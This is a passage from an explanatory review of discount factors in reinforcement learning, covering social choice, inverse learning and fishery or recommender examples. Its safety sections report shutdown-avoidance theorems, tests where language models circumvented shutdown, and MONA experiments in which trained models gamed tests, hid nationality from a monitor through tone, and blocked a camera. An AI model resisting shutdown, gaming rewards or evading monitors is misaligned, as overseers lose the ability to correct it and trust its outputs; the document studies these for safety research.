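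### Weights that depend on the past

The agent can also keep each person's discount rate and change the weights over time. After each step, it multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after a day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works, as it planned to.

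This makes the combined reward non-Markovian, because it depends on the past as well as on the present state and action. However, the agent needs to store only one extra number per person. With constant discount factors, these numbers depend only on how much time has passed. If the factors vary with states and actions, the numbers depend on which states the agent visited and which actions it took.

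The impatient side gets its way early on, but the more patient side gains influence over time. After ten days, work has 357 times the weight of play, so the impatient side has almost no say.

Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change any choice on a given day, so the theorem determines only the ratio between the weights, not the combined discount factor. A designer could use the highest individual factor (0.9 here) or rescale the weights so they always add up to 1. Pitis calls this choice a normative question and leaves it unanswered, warning researchers not to accept a solution "just because it seems to work".

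### Sharing power with later decision makers

The changing weights keep the agent consistent by making it follow the first day's preferences forever. That is a drawback if preferences change, or if each "day" is a generation with its own views, since later generations would then be carrying out their ancestors' wishes.

Even if every generation's opinion has some positive weight, a finite number of early generations would still decide everything when the future is endless and utilities are bounded. This is much like the dictatorship of the present that Chichilnisky's criterion rules out.

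Pitis also considers maximising the long-run average of the discounted values, which treats all days alike. Among policies that act the same way every day, working for ever is best by this measure. But playing once before working for ever would raise the first day's total from 3.00 to 3.20 and leave every later day's total at 3.00, so the rule rejects a change that helps one decision maker and harms none.

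He proposes two compromises. One is to follow the first day's plan for N steps and then reset the weights, which in the example means playing once every N days. The other, historical discounting, gradually reduces the influence of past decision makers:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × (fresh weight).

Here γᵢ is the person's own discount factor, γ is the combined one, and the fresh weight is the weight the person would get if the agent started again now. If η is 1, the weights set on the first day determine all later weights, while if η is 0, the agent uses fresh weights every day.

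Pitis tests this on an agent whose tastes change. Over the first ten steps, the agent shifts from a taste for constant play to a taste for occasional play. Under the second taste, which has a discount factor of 0.9, play earns reward only after a long enough break.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.3 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
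| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the first decision maker gives up only 3% of the best possible value, because its own discounting leaves little weight on the distant future. Later decision makers eventually get the occasional play they want. Raising η to 0.98 recovers nearly all of that 3% but makes them wait much longer. This is a single toy problem and doesn't determine the right η.

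The open question about the combined discount factor also matters more here, because the formula adds old weights to new ones. If tastes stay as they were in the original example and η is 0.65, the agent plays for three days and then works forever with a combined factor of 0.9, but plays forever with a combined factor of 1.

### The economists' versions

Economists had already found similar conflicts. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, who make joint decisions by adding up their utilities. Offered 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, they take the 10, because their discounted utilities total 20 and 19.5. If both options are a day further away, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

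In a large group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + t). This is a hyperbolic curve, like the one that comes from averaging over unknown hazard rates. A group can therefore appear to discount hyperbolically even though each member discounts exponentially.

Jackson and Yariv prove that if people with different discount factors share the same consumption, any smooth collective utility that respects unanimity and is time consistent must follow one person's preferences alone. Majority voting doesn't help, since it can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

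*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) uses an unusually demanding definition of time consistency. The paper distinguishes time consistency and stationarity from time invariance, which means that a planner uses the same ranking on every date, always counting time from the present. Any two of these properties imply the third.

Delaying both options by a day changes the couple's choice, so their preferences are not stationary and cannot be both time consistent and time invariant. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, which leaves inconsistency as the only possibility. Millner and Heal drop it instead, and show that a weighted sum is time consistent exactly when each person's weight after t periods is proportional to

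(starting weight) × γᵢ^t.

Pitis's changing weights follow the same rule when the discount factors are constant. If Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, Constantine has less than 1% of the total weight after ten periods.

In Jackson and Yariv's experiments, subjects chose payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of the subjects favoured the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that the subjects made one-off choices, which can only test stationarity. To test time consistency, the experimenters would have had to make the first period's payments and then ask the subjects to choose again. Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which fitted the data much better when the weights could change over time.

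Zuber, in *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), asks when a planner can respect the Pareto principle, ignore the past and still be time consistent. The conditions are strict, and if stationarity is also required, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. In his setting, unlike Jackson and Yariv's, each person can have a separate consumption stream.

The result also depends on whose agreement counts. Suppose that everyone alive has a discount factor of 0.5 or 0.8, and the choice is between 10 units this year and 12 next year. They all prefer the 10, so a Pareto principle that covers only the living requires the planner to choose it. Next year's generation prefers the 12. If its preferences count too, there is no unanimity, and the planner may choose the 12, as it would with a constant discount factor of 0.9. Some economists use a wider Pareto principle of this kind to reconcile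 a constant social rate with respect for people's preferences.

*On Multiple Discount Rates* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) considers a planner who has a single stream of welfare but conflicting advice on the discount rate. Suppose a project lowers welfare by 5 now and raises it by 8 next year, and the advisers recommend discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The project's value is −1 by the first factor and 1.4 by the second. An earlier draft of the paper sets out three ways to decide. The cautious Pareto rule ranks one stream above another only if it is better at every candidate factor, so it cannot compare the project with doing nothing. The utilitarian rule averages the two values to 0.2 and accepts the project. The maxmin rule uses only the lowest value and rejects the project.

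Choosing between averaging and maxmin is partly a choice about fairness. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How to choose a discount rate for long term public policies*, the conditions behind the utilitarian rule exclude certain comparisons of welfare between generations, while maxmin allows them and is based on a stronger idea of fairness between generations.

| | What the planner combines | Main requirements | Result |
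|---|---|---|---|
| *The aggregation of preferences* | Preferences over separate consumption streams | Pareto, no dependence on the past, time consistency, stationarity | Everyone must have the same constant rate |
| Jackson and Yariv | Preferences over shared consumption | Unanimity, stationarity, time invariance | One person decides |
| Pitis | Preferences over states and policies | Expected utility, Pareto indifference, time consistency, fixed weights | Everyone must have the same discount factor |
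| Millner and Heal | Preferences over shared consumption | Weighted sum, time consistency | Possible if weights shift towards the patient |
| Chambers and Echenique | Advice on the rate for one stream | Various fairness conditions | Averaging, maxmin or a "multi-utilitarian" rule |

### The twins and the oil

Millner and Heal use two stories to ask when a planner should give up time invariance. In the first, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and spends most of her share within ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returns when they are 70 ignores the past and divides what is left equally, taking money from Bertha to give to Ada. A time-consistent planner keeps the original division. Millner and Heal suspect that most people would think the second planner fairer.

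In the other story, a country finds enough oil to last for generations, and the citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract. Past and future citizens have no vote, so each generation will probably weigh its own members' opinions again from scratch. Millner and Heal find time invariance plausible here as a description of what people will do, but they don't claim it is right.

A household robot that works for the same couple for years is in a similar position to the twins' planner, and the day it starts work is a natural date to count from. An agent that serves successive generations has no such date, and if it keeps the weights from its first day, people born later have to live with a compromise between people who may all be dead.

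A person with a constant discount rate always has both time consistency and time invariance, so observing individuals' behaviour gives no evidence about which property a planner should keep for a group.

### Can an agent learn people's rates by watching them?

To combine people's discount rates, an agent first has to know them. Pitis's earlier work showed that an observer who sees only optimal behaviour can explain it with any fixed discount factor below 1, by choosing suitable rewards. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. They assume instead that the observer already knows how the person discounts, and ask how much behaviour then reveals about the person's rewards.

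Even a known discount curve can favour different actions at different times. In one example, the rewards are −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 for the benefit one step later. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan looks worthwhile, at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

A "resolute" person buys a gym membership, sticks to the plan and exercises. A "naïve" one buys the membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A "sophisticated" one foresees skipping the gym and doesn't buy the membership. All three have the same rewards and discount curve, so an observer who assumes the wrong type will misread what the person wants.

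Skalse and Abate prove that the rewards remain ambiguous even if the observer knows the type and has unlimited data. As a simpler example, suppose a person who gives the next step a weight of 0.5 usually takes 4 units now over another option. That option might yield 6 units at the next step or 3 now. Either would be worth 3 to this person, who would therefore behave the same way in both cases.

An adviser who uses a factor of 0.9 to correct for impatience needs to know whether the payment is 6 at the next step or 3 at once. A payment of 6 at the next step is worth 5.4, which is more than 4, so the adviser should recommend waiting, but 3 at once is still worse than 4. Skalse and Abate show that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every task certain to end within a fixed number of steps, whenever the adviser and the person give the next step different weights. An agent can therefore learn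 enough to imitate someone without learning enough to recommend a more patient plan to them.

### When a simple model of people misleads an adviser

Some agents need a person's discount rate only to predict what that person will do. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin et al., 2025) studies an app that encourages someone to reach a goal such as doing physical therapy. The app can send a reminder that makes the person temporarily more far-sighted. The simulated person discounts hyperbolically, while the app may assume a constant γ when predicting their behaviour. The designer has already decided that reaching the goal is the better outcome.

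Suppose a goal worth 1 is five steps away, and a distraction, such as watching television, is one step away. The person gives full weight to the next step and weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 to the four after it, so the goal is worth 0.2 to them now.

| Value of the distraction | What the person does unaided | App that assumes γ = 0.9 | App that assumes γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Takes the distraction | Sends no reminder, wrongly | Sends a reminder, rightly |
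| 0.15 | Goes to the goal | Sends no reminder, rightly | Sends a reminder, needlessly |

With γ = 0.9, the app calculates that the goal is worth 0.66 to the person and predicts that they will reach it without help. With γ = 0.5, it calculates a value of 0.06 and predicts that they will give up. The app therefore misses people who need help if γ is too high, and pesters people who don't if γ is too low.

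Moore and colleagues recommend γ = 1/(1+k), where k measures how steeply the person's hyperbolic discount curve falls. This γ applies the curve's first and steepest drop at every step, so the app never overestimates the person's patience. They prove that, in a simplified setting with known transitions, an app using this γ never misses a necessary reminder. Another common choice, e^(−k), is always lower and so leads to more needless reminders.

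They then ran simulations on 1,000 random problems in which the app had to learn how actions lead from one state to another. Apps with the recommended γ did better than apps that modelled the hyperbolic curve, even though the curve was the true model. The hyperbolic apps predicted the value of people's options more accurately, but errors in their learned transitions made them miss more of the people who needed help. When given the true transitions, the hyperbolic apps did about as well as an app with perfect information.

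A constant γ is therefore not always misleading, but its value matters. Adding 0.2 to the recommended γ led to more missed reminders and lower rewards. As the goal got further away, a higher γ described people better, and the recommended value lost its advantage over learning γ from behaviour. The app still needs an estimate of k, which Moore and colleagues suggest getting from a questionnaire.

All the people in these experiments were simulated, and none of them reversed their preferences as time passed. The model therefore leaves out customers who buy a gym membership and then don't exercise. Such customers might want help committing to exercise beforehand, and Moore and colleagues say it is unclear whether an app that assumes a constant γ could plan that help.

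## Do far-sighted agents serve the future better?

A designer who thinks future people's welfare matters as much as ours might want an agent with γ as close to 1 as possible, since an agent with a low γ will accept large losses in the distant future for small gains now. But a high γ gives an agent more reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, and people may need to shut it down if its goals turn out to be wrong.

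### What an impatient agent would give up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued against impatient agents in a 2008 essay. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, sparing one person from torture today counts as much as sparing about 168 people a century from now. Like many philosophers, he regards pure time preference as unjust, and he compares it to racial discrimination.

A powerful agent could act on these weights. Suppose it can leave the world as it is, with 1 unit of welfare a year for ever, or raise welfare by 1% for a century and ruin everything afterwards. At γ = 0.95, the first plan is worth 20 and the second 20.08, so the agent chooses the second, as it would for any gain above about 0.6%.

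Yudkowsky also criticised developers who proposed to avoid infinite sums by limiting an agent's planning horizon to a thousand years. Such an agent would accept an action that destroys the galaxy in year 1,001. If its horizon moves forward with time, it will want to prevent the destruction once that year comes within range, but by then it may be too late.

One reader replied that he had proposed a bounded utility function, which need not involve discounting. For example, an agent could score a future with T good years as T/(T + 1,000), regardless of when they occur. No future can score more than 1, so a one-in-a-billion chance of an endless good future is worth far less than a guaranteed thousand good years, which score 0.5. Yudkowsky answered that people whose own values are unbounded should never build an agent with bounded ones, because the damage could be infinite. The agent in the example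 would choose a guaranteed million good years over a 99.8% chance of a billion. Other readers asked why he assumed that human values are unbounded, and pointed out that unbounded values also cause problems when payoffs are enormous.

Another reader argued that a limited horizon would do less harm than Yudkowsky feared. People don't want to live in a galaxy that is about to explode, so an agent that tries to give the people of year 1,000 the world they want would prevent an explosion in year 1,001, even if its own horizon ended at year 1,000. But this works only if the agent serves people's real wishes. If its reward depends on how content they seem, it could hide the coming explosion from them instead.

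### Patience and keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied the opposite worry in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They left the agent's rewards open and asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by the discounted average reward per step that an optimal agent could get from a state onwards if its rewards were random. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in an "off" state has a power of 1/2, because it can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of the two states' rewards.

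A small example shows how γ matters. A robot can switch itself off for good, or walk for ten steps along a corridor to 99 rooms and stay in any one of them for ever. Every state, including "off", has a random reward between 0 and 1. The corridor rewards average 1/2, and the best of the 99 rooms averages 0.99. The chance that walking is better than switching off is therefore

½(1 − γ¹⁰) + 0.99γ¹⁰.

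| γ | Chance that staying on is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 94% |
| 0.999 | 98.5% |

An impatient robot mostly compares the "off" state with the corridor, while a patient one compares it with the best of the rooms.

Turner and colleagues prove that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with the same timing, then for every γ the first action is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards. This is because whenever the second action is optimal, swapping the rewards of its options with those of their copies makes the first action optimal. The corridor doesn't meet the timing condition, because the robot reaches "off" at once and the rooms only after ten steps.

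Their result on shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward, for which such delays don't matter. An agent that has shut down can't reach any other state, so if there are several other states where it could end up, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most arrangements of rewards. For γ merely close to 1, they conjecture that optimal agents also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

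These theorems cover optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, but trained agents are rarely optimal. The action that leads to more power can also be less likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

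"Most" also needs careful reading, because it refers to arrangements of rewards, and designers don't pick rewards at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that knowing what an agent would do if its rewards were rearranged tells us little about what it will do with the rewards it has. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

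### What a patient agent would pay to stay on

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, connects patience to shutdown without assuming random rewards. He considers an agent with a shutdown button and calls the agent patient if it will accept a loss at one step for a large enough gain at a later one. He assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is available, and that it cares only about how well it does at each step and when it shuts down.

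Suppose the agent would rather continue than shut down. Because it is patient, it would rather continue with a loss now and a larger gain later than continue as before. By transitivity, it prefers continuing with that loss and later gain to shutting down without the loss. It will therefore accept a loss now to prevent the shutdown. By a similar argument, an agent that prefers shutting down will accept a loss to make somebody press the shutdown button.

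In Thornley's example, an agent that discovers facts would rather find 101 at the second step than 50 at the first, so it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. For an agent that maximises a discounted sum, this requires only that γ exceed about 0.495. The amount it would give up rises steeply with γ. If the agent could find 100 facts at every later step, it would give up as many as 900 now to avoid shutdown at γ = 0.9, and 9,900 at γ = 0.99.

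Thornley thinks training impatient agents with discounted rewards is promising, but warns that impatience makes agents less useful. The approach works only if interfering with the shutdown button always requires the agent to sacrifice more than it is willing to. Training the agent to dislike interfering may not be enough either, because it might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training. A more patient agent would put more effort into finding new ones.

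Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticises a related theorem of Thornley's for leaving out what an agent can learn from a request to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about people may prefer to shut down. Thorstad doesn't direct this criticism at the theorem on patience, but it also matters for that theorem. If the request changes the agent's preference, patience makes the agent willing to give up more to be switched off, so patience strengthens whichever preference the agent has about shutdown.

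Thorstad also describes an attempt by Cullen and colleagues to remove that preference without making agents short-sighted. They trained agents to compare only futures of the same length and to choose between lengths at random. The agents learned to do this almost perfectly in small grid games, but Thorstad objects that this training makes them give up rewards. In a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, such an agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra steps.

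### Training with a short horizon

Developers can also shorten the horizon in training and rely on people for foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") as a safeguard against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Training adjusts each action based only on its immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

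Such training can still produce far-sighted behaviour. If the overseer's approval equals the true long-run value of each action, the agent learns the best long-run policy, much as Pitis showed that suitable rewards can produce optimal behaviour at γ = 0. But the agent has no incentive to prepare a trick that pays off only at a later step. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for the training objective, then compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards.

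In the first task, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The results were similar across ten runs of each method.

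In the second task, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve them. In the artificial data, the correct decision matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Both models learned to avoid the penalty, but the ordinarily trained one still conveyed nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt, and used the difference to decide. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

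The third task was a grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole, for a reward of 1, while a camera watches and ends the game. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and push both in. The fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box, as intended. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, which brought it closer to the horizons at which it cheats.

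MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder. For the systems of early 2025, they expected this drawback to outweigh the benefit and recommended more monitoring instead. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that simply contains the expected answers. The safeguard fails if approval depends on what happens after an action. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the model in training learned to pass nationality to the copy through its tone.

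*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast in the grid game and began testing a version in which a program learns to give the approval. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, includes MONA among the methods for addressing deception by AI agents. But the direct evidence still comes from two-step language tasks and a toy game, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on long, realistic projects.

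### From the training horizon to the agent's goals

Thornley's theorem is about the preferences an agent has after training, while γ in MONA is a setting of the training process, and the two can differ. For example, developers train language models to predict one token at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA removes only the incentive for multi-step cheating that comes from reinforcement learning. If other training has given a model a character with long-term aims, it may cheat anyway.

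Their experiments are nevertheless good evidence that the training horizon affects behaviour. In the programming task, models trained by either method tried multi-step cheating, but only ordinary training reinforced it. These results cover only the task the models trained on, so they don't show how much weight a model would give distant outcomes elsewhere.

Planning further ahead can also lower the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that plans one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that plans two steps ahead gets −91. For the same reason, a short-sighted agent could happen to take the first step of a long trick if that step brings an immediate reward.

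Krakovna and Kramar, whose 2023 work Thorstad discusses, tried to show more directly that training can lead agents to avoid shutdown. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives the right behaviour in the situations it met in training. Suppose one of these functions makes shutting down best in a new situation. If we swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, the resulting function fits the training equally well. An agent with this second function prefers to stay on if γ is high enough. If there are many such states, most of the functions the agent might have learned favour avoiding shutdown.

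Thorstad rejects the assumption that all reward functions are equally likely, because agents carry lessons over to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. His objection is convincing, but it leaves open how reliably an agent will generalise from ordinary requests to a shutdown it has strong reasons to avoid.

Tests on real models don't settle the matter either. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. A separate team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also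 explaining how to comply. The models may just have been trying to finish their task. The researchers tested models that were already trained and didn't vary the discount factor used in training, so the results can't show whether patience played any part.

A far-sighted agent may help or harm later people, depending on what else it values. Suppose an agent runs a city's heating and can give up 50 units of reward now to take over the power supply, which would earn it 1 more unit every year from next year on. The extra reward is worth 19 units at γ = 0.95, so the agent leaves the power supply alone, but 99 units at γ = 0.99, so it takes over. If the reward measures how well people are living, the takeover may benefit those alive in two centuries. But if the reward is based on thermometers that the agent can tamper with, those people will be left with an agent that controls their power supply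 in order to produce false readings.

A low γ isn't a safe choice either. An agent with γ = 0.95 and a perfect measure of welfare would still ruin the world a century from now in exchange for 1% more welfare until then.

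## Who sets the rate in practice, and is it treated as an ethical choice?

The UK Treasury publishes its discount rate, states how much of it is pure time preference, and commissions outside economists to review it. In reinforcement learning, whoever writes or runs the training code usually sets γ, and often gives no reason for the value.

### Defaults and searches

A user need not choose γ, because software often supplies a value. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used open-source library of reinforcement learning algorithms, defaults to 0.99. The default applies to each step, whether a step lasts a day or a hundredth of a second.

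Other researchers search for a value that works. In a grid search, they train the agent with each of several candidate values and keep the best. Denis warns that when rewards are rare and far away, only a tiny part of the range can lead to the best long-run policy. In the example of staying put or walking on, with a nearby reward of 0.05 and a walk of 500 steps, the agent walks on only if γ is above about 0.994. A search over 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 would produce three agents that stay put, and the researcher would have no sign in the results that a better plan exists. A researcher who drew γ at random between 0 and 1 would have a 0.6% chance of getting a value above the threshold, or 0.06% if the walk took 5,000 steps.

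Denis also describes a less formal search, in which researchers watch what the trained agent does and, if they don't like it, change γ or another setting and retrain until they do. Their opinion of the behaviour then determines γ, even if they never think of γ as expressing an opinion. But an afternoon's test won't show them harm that arrives in ten years.

This habit fits a wider difference between what Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the "inference culture" of economists and the "control culture" of engineers. Economists mostly use data to find out what people want and how their world works, while engineers typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute a good policy. An economist's model includes people's preferences, so its discount factor is a claim about those people that may be false. In Rawat's description, a reinforcement learning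 researcher's model consists of transition probabilities and a reward function. Neither contains γ, so researchers can easily regard γ as part of the algorithm.

The value of γ is often public, since anyone can look it up in released code. Rawat considers it essential to progress in the field that researchers release their code and document their settings. But the reason for choosing a value is harder to find. Without it, a reader can't tell whether 0.99 reflects a 1% chance of breakdown, a shortage of data, or a view that later rewards matter less.

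### Proposals to make the horizon public

Some researchers think the public should have a say in how far ahead reinforcement learning systems look. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper for policymakers, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) list "scoping the horizon" as one of four design choices that create risks for society. Their use of "horizon" covers not only γ but also how much of the world the system takes into account. For example, a self-driving car needs to consider more of the world to overtake and merge than to react to nearby obstacles, and more still to plan a whole route.

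Gilbert and colleagues don't regard a longer horizon as better in itself. A video service might lengthen its horizon so that its recommendations take account of what keeps both viewers and video makers on the platform. It then has to collect and combine information about both groups, which may reach people who shouldn't have it. Gilbert and colleagues call this risk "inappropriate flow".

Their remedy is the Reward Report, a document that designers write before they release a system and update as they learn how it behaves. In it they record what the system optimises, its horizon, and the alternatives they considered and rejected. Gilbert and colleagues want regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups to use these reports, and expect the reports to matter in court. In a negligence case, for instance, a company's defence that nobody could have foreseen some harm is weaker if the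 company wrote in its own report that the system ignores anything more than a week away.

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), the same group turned the proposal into a template with six sections. Designers give the planning horizon twice, once when they state the system's goal and again when they describe its environment. The paper defines γ in its introduction to reinforcement learning, but the template doesn't explicitly require it. A designer could therefore write that a system plans over a customer's whole subscription without disclosing that its γ gives the last months almost no weight. The report would reveal this if designers also had to give γ, the length of a step, the other values of γ they tried and the reason for their final choice. They could record a later change to γ, such as a move from 0.9 to 0.99, in the template's existing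 change log.

Denis asks about the ethics of discounting more directly. Researchers often justify γ with inflation and interest, but he doubts that reasons suited to people with finite lives carry over to agents that run forever. In economic and environmental policy, he asks how we should discount the value of a clean environment, and "Is discounting the future ethical in such settings?" He also asks whether discounting might lead us into an arbitrarily bad state that we can never leave, and what it means morally to deliberately run a suboptimal algorithm forever.

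Denis raises these as questions and doesn't argue for answers. The last question takes Blackwell optimality as the standard, so it is less compelling where γ describes a real risk, such as a constant chance of breaking down. His worry about a permanently bad state is harder to dismiss, because the society in Lauwers's forest example ends up in such a state however close γ is to 1.

### Does changing γ change who bears the costs?

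One way to tell whether γ matters ethically in a particular system is to change γ while keeping the rewards and step length fixed, and see whether the burdens fall on different people or on the same people at different times.

In many uses of reinforcement learning, researchers who tune the discount factor γ are choosing a computational setting and don't need to defend it on ethical grounds. A chess program, for example, gets a reward only for the result of the game. A different γ may make it win faster or learn more slowly, but nobody is worse off. The same is true of a robot in a simulated maze.

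Even when a system harms people, the fault may lie in its rewards rather than its discount rate. Denis discusses CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent trained by OpenAI drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI blamed the reward function. Denis suggests that the agent's γ may instead have been too low for it to value finishing.

Whether a higher γ would help depends on what happens after the finish. Suppose circling earns 1 point a step forever, while finishing takes 50 steps, earns 100 points and ends the game. At γ = 0.9, circling is worth 10 points and finishing 0.5. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 100 and 61, and at γ = 0.999, 1,000 and 95. No γ makes finishing the better plan, so the designer has to change the rewards. Denis's explanation works only if an agent that finishes goes on to earn more than it could by circling.

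Gilbert and colleagues' driving example has elements of both problems. They reason that a self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, which makes the drivers around it react defensively. Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second and travels at 50 km/h. Braking gently to a halt takes about seven seconds, or 70 steps. A penalty for a hard stop 70 steps away keeps 49% of its full weight at γ = 0.99 but only 0.06% at γ = 0.9, which gives the car almost no incentive to slow down early.

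But they warn that with too long a horizon, the car may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for congestion miles ahead, delaying the drivers behind it. Other drivers are worse off in both cases because the car's rewards leave them out. Changing γ changes how they are affected, but no value of γ adds them to the rewards.

A recommender system can give a clearer result. Suppose that a video app earns a reward of 1 for each minute watched and can show either of two kinds of video. Sensational videos hold each user for 30 minutes a day, but 2% of the remaining users give up the app for good each day. Calmer videos hold each user for 20 minutes, and 0.5% leave. If q is the share that leaves each day, the value of a user who watches m minutes a day is

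m + γ(1−q)m + γ²(1−q)²m + … = m / [1 − γ(1−q)].

With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.9, sensational videos are worth 254 and calmer ones 191. With γ = 0.99, sensational videos are worth 1,007 and calmer ones 1,338. The app switches to calmer videos at a γ of about 0.976, an effective horizon of 41 days. The company therefore determines what its users watch when it chooses γ, and the users have no part in that choice.

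A patient app isn't necessarily better for its users. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a system with a longer horizon could learn to recognise when someone is about to log off and show them something to stop them. It then becomes hard to distinguish videos that people value from videos that they can't stop watching. A longer horizon helps users only if staying on the app is good for them, and minutes watched don't measure that.

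In a fishery, γ can matter even if nobody disputes the reward. Suppose that a program manages an unfished stock of 100,000 slow-growing fish and gets a reward of 1 for each fish caught. If it leaves S fish in the sea, the stock grows by the next year by

0.05 × S × (1 − S/100,000).

Leaving one more fish costs a reward of 1 now and makes 1 + 0.05(1 − 2S/100,000) more fish available next year. The best stock to leave is the one at which γ times that number equals 1, so

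S = 50,000 × [1 − (1/γ − 1)/0.05],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The program fishes the stock down to this level in the first year and then catches only each year's growth.

| γ per year | Caught in the first year | Caught in each later year | Stock left in the sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 51,001 | 1,249 | 48,999 |
| 0.99 | 60,101 | 1,199 | 39,899 |
| 0.97 | 80,928 | 772 | 19,072 |
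| 0.95 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering γ gives more fish to the people fishing in the first year and fewer to everyone after them. At 0.95, later generations get nothing. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that the owner of a slow-growing stock, such as whales, can make the most money by wiping it out if the discount rate is high enough. A programmer could cause the same outcome by accident by using monthly steps and leaving γ at the software's default of 0.99. The yearly factor is then about 0.89, and the best plan is again to catch every fish at once.

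Testing γ this way only works if the simulation runs long enough and includes the people affected. A fishery model that stops after ten years, for example, would leave out most of the loss. Researchers also have to check that a change in behaviour isn't just poor learning from too little data.

A system can also reflect judgements about time even when changing γ makes no difference to what it does. Pitis proved that a designer can choose rewards that produce the same optimal behaviour at any γ below 1. A fishery program that gets a large penalty for letting the stock fall below 40,000 might leave the same number of fish at γ = 0.95 as at γ = 0.99. In that case, its designer has protected later generations through the reward, and anyone who wants to challenge that decision should examine the reward.

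### Time preferences that nobody set

When developers train large language models by reinforcement learning, γ usually applies over pieces of text or steps in a task, not months or years, and nobody sets a rate for outcomes in the world. But people ask these models for advice about savings or careers and increasingly let them act, so the models still choose between earlier and later benefits.

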